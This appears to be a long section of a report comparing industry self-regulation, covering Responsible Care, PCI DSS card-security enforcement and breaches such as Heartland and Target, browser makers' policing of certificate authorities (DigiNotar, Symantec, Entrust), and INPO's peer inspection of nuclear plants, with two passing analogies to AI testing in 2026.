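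Total emissions from the Canadian association's members, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues caution that government reporting rules and legal limits contributed to the fall. However, the members and outsiders they consulted agreed that Responsible Care had helped ensure that all members made cuts, not just the leaders. This is hard to test because the association's members accounted for more than 90% of Canadian capacity, so few companies outside it were left for comparison.

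Canadian officials also argued against expelling offenders. An expelled company would keep making chemicals and could still damage the industry's reputation, but the remaining members would no longer have influence over it. Keeping offenders, however, made the badge less credible. In 1995, for example, Tioxide received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation while it was a member.

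Responsible Care did better at protecting companies from the effects of one another's accidents. Barnett and King found that, after the American programme began, the average accident's effect on other companies' share prices became negligible. Members and non-members both benefited, but the improvement came when the accident was at a member's plant. They suggest that plant tours and openness with local communities had reassured outsiders, although they did not measure this outreach directly. An association can protect its industry's reputation without reducing the industry's pollution, a danger that King and Lenox had already pointed out.

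Reassurance can also weaken the case for regulation. The Canadian association argued that voluntary programmes "need to be backed up by a government willing to actually regulate". But Moffet and colleagues report that the association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and lobbied against some of the stronger powers the government wanted in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act.

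## PCI DSS: card security rules enforced by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. The chemical associations relied mainly on persuasion, but the card brands behind PCI DSS, such as Visa and Mastercard, can set conditions for accepting cards, charge for lapses and, as a last resort, cut a company off. Few shops can do without card payments, so the brands have power over them, much as browser makers have power over websites. The brands used this power to get most large American merchants to submit to checks. The checks' effect on the security of card data is harder to establish, because several companies lost millions of card numbers shortly after passing them.

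### From five rulebooks to one

Each card brand originally had its own security programme, so a shop that accepted several kinds of card had to satisfy several sets of rules. The brands combined their requirements in PCI DSS in December 2004. Six months later, news broke that thieves had taken 40 million card numbers from CardSystems, a company that processed payments for merchants. CardSystems had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete. Visa and American Express stopped using CardSystems, and another company bought it.

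In September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve the people who check compliance. Each brand remained responsible for its own compliance programme, according to the council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The five founders share ownership and governance equally, according to the council's *Founding Members*.

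The standard has 12 main requirements, such as installing firewalls, restricting access and monitoring networks. By 2009 these had grown to more than 225 detailed requirements with 525 testing criteria. The most basic rule bars merchants from keeping the sensitive data from a card's magnetic stripe, which criminals need to make counterfeit cards.

Merchants and banks can join the council as participating organisations, comment on drafts and elect most of an advisory board. More than 500 organisations had joined by the time of a congressional hearing in March 2009, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, told the hearing that the card companies and banks still held all the power. The council replied that Michaels had never joined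 or sent in its views.

### How the duty reaches the shop

A card brand runs a network that connects the bank that issued a customer's card with the merchant's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The brand usually has no contract with the merchant. Instead, it binds the acquiring bank to its rules, and that bank binds the merchant, sometimes through a processing company. The council is not a party to these contracts. Its general manager, Robert Russo, told Congress that it had no authority to check merchants, enforce the standard or impose fines.

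Penalties are passed down the same chain of contracts. In 2012 and 2013, malware at Spec's, a chain of liquor stores in Texas, exposed more than 550,000 cards. Visa and Mastercard charged the cost of the fraud and of replacing cards to the acquiring bank, a unit of Citigroup. Citigroup passed the bill to the processor First Data, as the law firm Manatt recounts in *Cincinnati Court Rules Against Merchant Services Company Over Data Breach Fines*. First Data tried to pass it to Spec's, but a federal appeals court ruled that their contract did not allow this. The relevant clause covered routine fees, and the court considered the charges "unique, one-off liabilities", according to Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*. One badly drafted contract can therefore prevent a penalty from reaching the merchant.

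When the contracts pass these charges down to a shop that loses card numbers, the shop pays for some of the harm it causes others. Much of the cost would otherwise fall on the banks that issued the cards, and Visa's recovery programme reimburses them for part of it. But David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, which represents merchants, told the hearing that PCI DSS was largely a tool for moving risk from the banks and card companies to others.

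Visa also offered large American merchants and their banks $20 million in incentives to comply, and from October 2007 it made compliance a condition of certain lower transaction fees. It published a list of service providers that had passed their checks. Visa told the House committee that by 2009 about 90% of large American merchants and 80% of service providers had shown that they complied. These figures count companies that passed a check, so they are better evidence that commercial pressure gets companies to comply than that the companies were secure.

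### How a company shows that it complies

Compliance verification depends on a merchant's size and, after a theft, becomes much more thorough:

1. The acquiring bank places the merchant in a level, based mainly on its annual number of card transactions. Visa's top level starts at six million. Level 2 covers one to six million, level 3 covers online merchants with 20,000 to one million, and level 4 covers the rest.
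2. Most smaller merchants complete a self-assessment questionnaire, which varies with the way they take payments.
3. The largest merchants usually hire a qualified security assessor, a company that the council has approved. The assessor interviews staff, examines documents and systems, and writes a report on compliance.
4. Where the rules call for external scans, an approved scanning vendor probes the systems for known weaknesses at least once a quarter. The merchant has the final responsibility for deciding which systems belong in the scan.
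5. After a suspected theft, a forensic investigator looks for its cause and for breaches of the standard. The brand then decides what the acquiring bank owes.

The company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor who finds too many faults may lose next year's work to a more lenient competitor. The council trains and tests assessors, and in 2008 it began reviewing the quality of their work. Its reviewers check whether an assessor has completed and documented every test. That can expose careless paperwork, but it may miss a network connection that the assessor never knew about.

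### Heartland: the wall that had doors in it

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for about 230,000 merchants. It divided its computers into an office network, for tasks such as email, and a protected network for card data. In late December 2007, a hacker got into the office network through a payroll application. Heartland noticed the intrusion within two days but did not remove all the malicious software.

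Heartland's assessor, Trustwave, started work on that year's compliance report in January 2008. Trustwave interviewed 18 employees, reviewed 17 documents and certified Heartland as compliant that spring. Heartland had told Trustwave about a weakness in its systems, but not that an intruder had exploited it. By 14 May the intruder had reached the card network. Visa raised the alarm in October, and Heartland announced the theft in January 2009. The thieves had taken more than 88 million card numbers.

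Trustwave's earlier scans had left out the payroll application because the office network was supposed to be separate from the card network, but investigators found at least three connections between the two. Some of the AI tests of 2026 failed in a similar way, with everyone involved assuming a separation that nobody had confirmed.

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers. A Visa executive attributed the theft to a lack of "ongoing compliance", which implies that Heartland's security had weakened after the assessment. But Visa formally blamed the payroll weakness, which dated from July 2007, and the connections between the networks. The compliance report mentioned remote access to the card network. If these connections broke the rules, Heartland was probably breaking them on the day it passed. According to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*,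 Visa concluded that Trustwave had certified Heartland incorrectly.

The standard also had a gap. Heartland told a Senate committee in 2009 that industry rules did not require encryption of data moving through its internal systems, which was the data the thieves had intercepted. Russo argued that a company that followed the other rules "religiously" would not need such encryption, and that many merchants could not afford it. Jones said Michaels had spent three years asking, without success, to send encrypted card data to its bank.

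### Target: certified in September, robbed in November

Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed its assessment on 20 September 2013. Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*, names Trustwave as the assessor. Attackers first entered Target's network on 12 November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses. They had stolen a password from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's systems for billing. By the end of the month they had installed malware on most of Target's cash registers.

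Target's security software raised urgent alerts as the attackers installed more programs to send the stolen data out. Staff did not act on the alerts, much as OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

Within days, Target hired Verizon to examine the security of its network. Verizon found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every register in every store, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained the confidential report. An assessor had approved the payment part of that network three months earlier. Target may have changed something in between, but such a complete lack of internal barriers probably didn't arise in three months.

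Target had reported $61 million in breach costs by April 2014, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014). In August, Target (2014) announced $148 million in gross breach expenses for a single quarter, partly to cover claims by the card networks.

### Who pays for a wrong certificate

Little of this cost has fallen on assessors. Two banks sued Trustwave and Target on 24 March 2014 but had dropped the case by 1 April, according to eWeek's *Banks Drop Class-Action Suit Against Target, Trustwave* (2014).

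Visa's formula put Heartland's liability to Visa at $138 million, and the two settled for $60 million. Two insurers that had paid Heartland a total of $30 million tried to recover it from Trustwave. In its 2007 contract with Heartland, Trustwave did not guarantee that Heartland was compliant or secure, and one clause limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received. The insurers put those fees at about $80,000. In March 2024, a Delaware judge ruled that a trial would have to decide whether the limit covered the insurers' claim and whether Trustwave had done its work with proper care.

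Under a 2005 agreement, Heartland could also earn commission by referring its own customers to Trustwave. So Trustwave was checking a company that paid it and could bring it more business, which gave it reasons to keep Heartland happy. The contract also left Trustwave with little to lose from a mistake. None of this shows that Trustwave was lenient on purpose, especially since Heartland had not told it about the break-in.

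The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, looked into such conflicts in March 2016, when it ordered nine assessors, including Verizon and PricewaterhouseCoopers, to explain how they worked. It asked how often they refused to find a client compliant, whether clients could influence draft reports, and what other services they sold to clients. The agency was gathering information and did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

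### A standard that cannot fail

Russo told Congress that the council had "never found a breached entity" in full compliance at the time of a breach, and Visa made nearly the same claim. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, one day after learning that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. By the brands' account, Hannaford could not have been compliant, even though it had passed.

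Russo explained that an assessment shows compliance at one moment, while a merchant has to stay compliant all the time. He compared a merchant to a homeowner who passes a fire inspection and then lets the smoke alarm batteries run down. This is reasonable up to a point, since security does decay. Russo had also just told Congressman Ben Ray Luján that merchants were responsible for monitoring their own systems. Luján replied that if an inspector came back after a fire and found the system inadequate, whoever was responsible for monitoring it had not done their job.

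The larger problem is that the claim would probably be true even if the standard did nothing. If a company has a 99% chance of meeting each of 225 requirements on a given day, and the chances are independent, it will meet all of them on only about one day in ten. An investigator who searches its systems after a theft will therefore almost always find some lapse, and the brands can then count the theft as a failure to comply. The absence of compliant victims is therefore poor evidence that compliance prevents theft.

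Target said in its March 2014 annual filing that it had been found compliant the previous autumn but expected the card networks' investigator "to claim that we were not in compliance", according to the Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach*. Senate staff could already name several relevant rules, including those on default accounts and monitoring important files. Another rule required stronger login checks for remote access to payment networks, but the contractor's billing system was not technically part of the payment network.

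A lapse is more informative if it explains how the thieves got in. Visa's head of fraud control, Joseph Majka, said that the thieves had used simple methods, all of which the standard addressed. The council cited a 2009 Verizon study in which 95% of breached organisations lacked effective monitoring of network access. These findings suggest that some of the rules are worth following. To measure how much the rules help, researchers would have to examine, just as thoroughly, similar companies that had not suffered a theft, and compare the results.

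Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, asked for hard evidence that the standard had reduced thefts or fraud. Russo said the council did not keep such statistics, and later pointed out that card fraud rates were at historic lows. Those rates also depend on fraud detection software and other measures. Majka's best evidence was that merchants had deleted old card data, so a thief could no longer find several years' worth in one place. Jones thought card data was safer than before PCI DSS, but would probably have become safer even without the standard.

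### Compliance between inspections

Verizon's Payment Security Reports come closest to supplying the missing comparison. They track the share of organisations that meet every requirement at an interim check between annual assessments. That share rose from about a tenth in the early 2010s to 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 36.7% in 2018 and 27.9% in 2019. It rose again to 43.4% in 2020. Even in 2016, the best of these years, about 45% of the organisations failed to keep up all the controls they needed to pass.

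Verizon has also reported over many years that none of the breached companies it investigated was fully compliant. This is some evidence that compliance helps, because a fair number of ordinary companies did pass their interim checks. But a forensic investigation is more thorough than an interim check, which may explain part of the difference. Verizon also sells assessments and investigations, so it gains if companies believe they need more help with compliance. Its sample consists of organisations that sought these services and may not represent merchants in general.

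### Genesco challenges the verdict

The same card brand writes the rules, decides whether a merchant has broken them, and sets the charge, which can cost the merchant millions. The shoe and hat retailer Genesco challenged this arrangement after hackers intercepted card data on its network in 2010. Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's two acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, which recovered the money from Genesco.

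Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had complied with PCI DSS, that Visa lacked adequate proof that thieves had taken all the accounts in question, and that the charges were penalties that contract law does not allow. As at Heartland, the data had passed through Genesco's network unencrypted, which the standard permitted. The court refused to dismiss the case, but the companies settled, so the courts never fully tested Visa's method.

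Few merchants can afford such a lawsuit, and a merchant that wins still needs to accept Visa cards. The brands have more discretion. When Visa took Heartland off its list in 2009, it did not penalise merchants that continued to use Heartland, and it promised to work towards relisting the company. Dropping CardSystems had shown that exclusion was possible, but cutting off Heartland, which served 230,000 merchants, would have hurt many businesses that had done nothing wrong.

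The brands and banks could also have reduced the value of stolen data by changing the cards. In Britain, where they introduced cards with chips and PINs, losses on the relevant transactions fell by 67% between 2004 and 2007, according to figures that Clarke cited. American banks were still issuing cards with magnetic stripes. Hogan wanted merchants to stop keeping card numbers, and said the industry had dismissed his federation's proposal in 2007 without considering its merits. Visa said it did not require merchants to keep full numbers. Merchants answered that they needed the numbers to find receipts for disputed sales, and that their banks could reverse a sale if they failed to find the receipt. The rule-makers left their own product largely unchanged and put the work on their customers, a form of capture that the chemical code did not have.

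### State laws and version 4

Three American states gave parts of this private system the force of law. In 2007, Minnesota adopted the rule against keeping certain sensitive card data after a transaction. A company that breaks this rule and then has data stolen must reimburse the banks for their costs. A broader Nevada law, passed in 2009, requires businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS. A compliant business is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Because the card brands own the council that updates the standard, they can in effect change what Nevada's law requires.

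Washington's 2010 law makes certain large businesses and processors reimburse banks for replacing cards if their carelessness led to a theft. But it protects a company that passed an annual assessment within the year before the breach, and for this purpose nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards. The card brands take the opposite approach. Washington's rule gives companies certainty, but it would also protect one whose assessor had missed an obvious security flaw, so the quality of the assessment matters even more.

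The council published version 4 of the standard in March 2022 and gave companies until 31 March 2025 to meet 51 of its new requirements. One extends multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) to all access to the systems that hold card data. Another requires companies to review their security logs with automated tools. Others require merchants to keep a list of the scripts that run on their online payment pages, justify each one and check for tampering, because criminals insert code into these pages to copy card numbers as customers type them.

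In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council removed the script rules from the shortest questionnaire, which is for merchants that outsource all card handling. Online merchants that use this questionnaire must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to attacks from scripts.

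## Web certificates: rules enforced by browser makers

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key, which the browser uses to set up a secure connection. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser relies on a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

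Any authority on the list can generally sign a certificate for any website. Even if a bank chooses the most careful authority, an attacker who breaks into the most careless one can impersonate the bank. The companies that make browsers decide which authorities stay on the list. An authority they remove has little left to sell, because visitors to its customers' sites see a warning page. Card brands have similar power over shops, but browser makers have used theirs even against one of the largest authorities.

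### Rules, votes and audits

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of certificate authorities and companies whose software relies on certificates, mainly browser makers. Its Baseline Requirements include rules on how authorities verify applicants, how long a certificate may last, and how soon an authority must revoke (cancel) a faulty one. The deadline is 24 hours for some faults and five days for others. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), browser makers adopted these requirements as a minimum for joining their lists. So an authority that ignores the requirements risks being removed from those lists.

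Members vote in two classes. A change needs two thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers, so either class can block it.

Authorities also hire auditors, who commonly use the WebTrust criteria, and browser makers receive the reports. As with card security assessments, the company being audited pays the auditor.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed in *Black Tulip* how an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff found out on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. They revoked the false certificates they could find, consulted a security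 company, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the intrusion.

They had missed a certificate that worked for any Google site. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning he had seen in Chrome, Google's browser, which had an extra check for Google's own certificates. Without that check, the attack might have lasted much longer, because an authority that browsers trusted had signed the false certificate.

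Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its Firefox browser within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) complained that DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla also objected that nobody knew how far the breach went. The intruder had controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records and had tampered with those records. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others.

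DigiNotar's defences were poor. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, found that the public web servers ran outdated software, the machines he examined had no antivirus protection, and a weak password opened every signing server. A security company had been regularly testing and auditing DigiNotar.

The Dutch government at first asked Mozilla to exempt the government's own DigiNotar certificates, and Mozilla agreed. After an audit, the government withdrew its assurance, according to a Mozilla statement quoted on Launchpad, a site for software developers. On 3 September the government said it no longer trusted DigiNotar, and a director acting for the state took over the company's operations. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post.

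### Certificate Transparency

In the DigiNotar case, the only records of what the authority had signed were its own. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google developed after such attacks, puts a record where outsiders can read it:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day.
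3. The authority normally builds these timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without enough valid timestamps, so an authority can't simply leave one out of the logs and expect it to work.
5. The logs are append-only: operators may add entries but not change or delete them. Software condenses all the entries into one short code, which the operator signs. Any change to an old entry would alter the code, and outsiders can check that each new version of the log still contains the previous one.
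6. Website owners, researchers and rival authorities search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

The logs can't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and they help only if someone checks them. But checking them doesn't require cooperation from the authority or its auditor.

In 2015 Symantec, a security company that owned several of the best-known certificate authorities, admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, one of which was Google. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) recounts that Google then found several more using only public certificate logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec searched again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

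### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted a list of suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. Many came from CrossCert, a South Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates in its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed cases in which CrossCert broke the rules. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Symantec closed the partner programme and promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and to review over 20,000 from other partners.

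Symantec argued that it had supervised its partners through WebTrust audits. But CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, another partner had used an unlicensed auditor, and a third had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements. Symantec had noticed few of these problems before 2016.

Symantec's auditors had reported in 2015 that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody was reviewing certain system logs. Mozilla received those reports and, by its own account, did not object. An audit can find a serious fault and still change nothing if the people with power over the company don't act on it.

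Removing Symantec was much harder than removing DigiNotar. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, quoted an estimate that Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. If browsers had rejected them all at once, a large part of the web would have stopped working properly. Google first proposed August 2017 as the start date. After months of public argument, it settled on April 2018 for Symantec's older certificates and October 2018 for nearly all the rest, according to *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Mozilla adopted a similar timetable. Symantec's customers had 21 months from Ayer's post to move.

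Symantec could have rebuilt its systems while another company issued certificates for it, but it chose to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and 30% of DigiCert's stock, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). Symantec's size helped it get more time and a good price, but it still lost its place on the list.

### Entrust, 2024

Browser makers removed Entrust, an American certificate authority, for breaking the rules, not because of a break-in. Its main offence looks trivial. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team pointed out that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to a document describing its practices. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* records that Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and refused to revoke the existing ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing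 link put nobody at risk, and that revocation would hurt its customers, and it proposed changing the rule. After strong criticism Entrust agreed to revoke them, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55%, although the rules required revocation within five days.

On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla reached the same decision on 31 July. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it made in 2020 and then broke.

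In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules and described the resulting errors as unrelated to security. Other authorities made mistakes too, and Mozilla (2024) charted 136 open incidents across the industry between 1 January and 20 May. The better argument against Entrust is that an authority needing months to replace certificates with a harmless fault would probably struggle to replace dangerous ones within a day.

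The sanction was also gentler than before. Chrome rejected only certificates issued on or after 12 November 2024, and Firefox those issued after 30 November, so websites could keep using their existing certificates until they expired. Chrome relied on timestamps from the public logs, because authorities write the issue date themselves and some had backdated certificates to evade earlier deadlines. Entrust arranged to keep serving customers by vetting applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and take responsibility for any incidents.

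The effects were harder to contain outside browsers. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer warned that many other programs also use Mozilla's list.

### The vote that Apple overruled

A certificate records what was true when the authority signed it. The owner may later sell the domain or lose the secret key, and browsers have no fully reliable way to learn that an authority has revoked a certificate. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage, but website operators must replace their certificates more often, and many did this by hand.

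Browser makers wanted to limit certificate lifetimes to about a year. In February 2017, one certificate authority voted for the limit and 24 voted against it (Helme, *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*). A month later, the CA/Browser Forum compromised with *Ballot 193* (2017), which cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days.

Google tried again in 2019. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) failed even though all seven members on the browser side voted for it, because only 11 certificate authorities did, while 20 voted against and two abstained. Explaining Entrust's no vote in *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) argued that the proposers had not provided a comprehensive security analysis, and pointed out that 81% of the DigiCert customers who answered a survey opposed the change. In the same survey, 70% had no automation for replacing certificates.

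In February 2020 Apple announced that its software would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Apple might also remove authorities that issued longer ones from its list, according to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020). DigiCert's Coclin wrote in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* (2020) that Apple had acted "unilaterally" after the Forum had voted the idea down. By June, Chrome and Firefox were ready to follow, according to Vumetric's *Remember when we warned in February Apple will crack down on long-life* (2020). Few websites can do without visitors who use iPhones, so Apple's decision effectively set the limit for the whole web.

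The next reduction went through the Forum. In January 2025 its members began discussing Apple's proposed schedule, which lowers the maximum lifetime to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. This time, when they voted in April, 25 authorities voted yes, none voted no and five abstained, including Entrust. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. Authorities may have become more willing to accept short lifetimes as automatic renewal spread, and the schedule gave their customers four years to adapt. But they knew that Apple could act without them. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, a blog post by a company that sells certificate management software, argues that the browser makers' unity made the result inevitable. If the authorities had voted no, they might only have lost their influence over the timetable.

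### The power of a few companies

Browser makers are better placed to enforce rules than the authorities' auditors. They don't depend on an authority's fees, they can carry out a decision with a software update, and the logs give them evidence that the authority can't hide. They also have a strong motive, because false certificates expose their users to attack and can be used to imitate the browser makers' own websites. If the authorities' votes had been final, the 825-day limit would have lasted beyond 2019 and perhaps beyond 2020.

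But very few companies hold this power. Only two browser makers, Apple and Mozilla, voted on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), alongside 19 certificate authorities. Website operators have to replace their certificates when browser makers change the rules, but as customers they have no vote. The rules also aren't always clear. In May 2020, an employee of an Italian certificate authority asked Apple to state publicly that longer-lasting certificates would count as a breach of its policy, because Apple's public notice didn't mention this (Santoni, 2020, *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*).

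Google's policy requires an authority to offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of trusting it, and Google decides whether it does. Google also has its own interests in the certificate business. In 2017, someone asked half-jokingly in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a forum thread started by the user sahsanu, whether the action against Symantec was related to Google's plans to start an authority. The evidence against Symantec was strong enough to explain the action without that motive. Still, Google exempted a few independently run authorities that operated under Symantec's signature, and according to Mozilla's records, Google and Apple were the only outside companies left in Symantec's main programme for such authorities by April 2017. Google reasonably required these authorities to have passed separate audits, but the decision would have been more convincing if it had come from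 a judge with no stake in the outcome.

Browser makers do face some restraints. They argue their cases on public mailing lists, and before acting, Mozilla let Symantec respond to each charge and confirm the facts. Google postponed its Symantec deadline after objections. Mozilla makes its own decisions, so an authority that Google treated unfairly might keep its place in Firefox. That would do little for the authority's business, because a website can't use a certificate that fails in Chrome. An authority that loses its place has no independent appeals body and can turn only to the browser makers or the courts.

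## INPO: peer inspection among nuclear operators

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that they founded in 1979 and still fund. Card brands and browser makers, by contrast, enforce rules on companies that depend on them. INPO sends about 20 people into every plant roughly every two years, whereas Responsible Care left its American members to assess themselves for years. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, INPO has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant.

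### Why the operators needed one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A year later, William Lee, chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was a mistake. According to the NRC's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), Lee and his colleagues saw the need for a joint body within two months of the accident. In October 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. The operators founded INPO that December.

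In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how the Three Mile Island accident changed the nuclear industry. Officials told him that before the accident, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a model for oil companies. It quotes Rees's explanation that nuclear operators united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

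The companies were hostages because a careless operator's accident could put a careful one out of business. Chemical companies had a milder version of this problem. Nuclear operators feared that another meltdown would turn the public and politicians against every reactor. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan later had this effect in Germany, spurring it to close all its nuclear plants (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

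INPO's founders chose Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus, as president from 107 candidates. INPO's budget grew from $11 million in 1980 to $99 million by 2010, and each company paid according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Government agencies often struggle to do this.

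INPO's directors are all executives of the companies it inspects, which creates an obvious risk of capture. But unlike the chemical associations, INPO does not lobby. Jim Ellis, its president in 2010, said that it "specifically, legally and philosophically" could not act as an advocate for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The oil spill commission considered the separation of safety inspections from lobbying so important that it ruled out the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, as the home of a similar body.

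### From the visit to the private room

When the oil spill commission described INPO's evaluations, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. About a third of each visiting team worked permanently for INPO, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. Nobody on the team could come from the company under inspection. The visitors knew from their own jobs how a well-run control room should work, and they took ideas home.

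The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched people operate, repair and manage the plant, and tested operators in a simulator. It then spent a week writing its report and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president. INPO discouraged box-ticking, so the report was not a checklist. The plant had to reply with a plan for each problem. INPO gave weak plants more attention and arranged help from stronger ones. If a lesson was useful elsewhere, INPO shared it with the other operators without naming the plant.

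Every plant also received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and told them all the grades. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive described the effect as "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At the dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

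This could work because the people in the room knew enough to recognise an excuse and had a reason to care. They could also lend staff to the company in trouble. About 40% of plants received a 1 and another 40–50% a 2. Such high grades could mean that the plants were good or that the inspectors were lenient, and outsiders could not tell which.

Operators pay higher insurance premiums for plants with worse INPO grades, on top of the embarrassment. They jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants, decontamination and lost power production. An operator that leaves INPO must show the insurer that it has equally good oversight, and none had tried by 2011. The commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing a departing operator's cover, so operators had little practical choice about staying.

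Its policies cover the operators' own losses, and a federal law limits what they owe for an accident. The discount therefore rewards a company directly for protecting its reactor and only indirectly for protecting its neighbours. These aims largely coincide at a nuclear plant, because a meltdown ruins the owner's reactor too.

### Peach Bottom: two years of warnings

Managers at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not respond to peer pressure. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the history in a confidential letter to the company's directors in January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it later became public.

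In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found declining performance and told the company's two top executives so in person. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate warned the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low", but found the managers defensive. INPO sent another team in April 1986, and Pate met the executives privately that month. After an inspection in October, INPO raised the grade to 4.

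The NRC had no more success at first. In June 1986, it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors and complained that the operators were complacent. In November, its chairman warned the chief executive in a private meeting. A larger fine might have had more effect.

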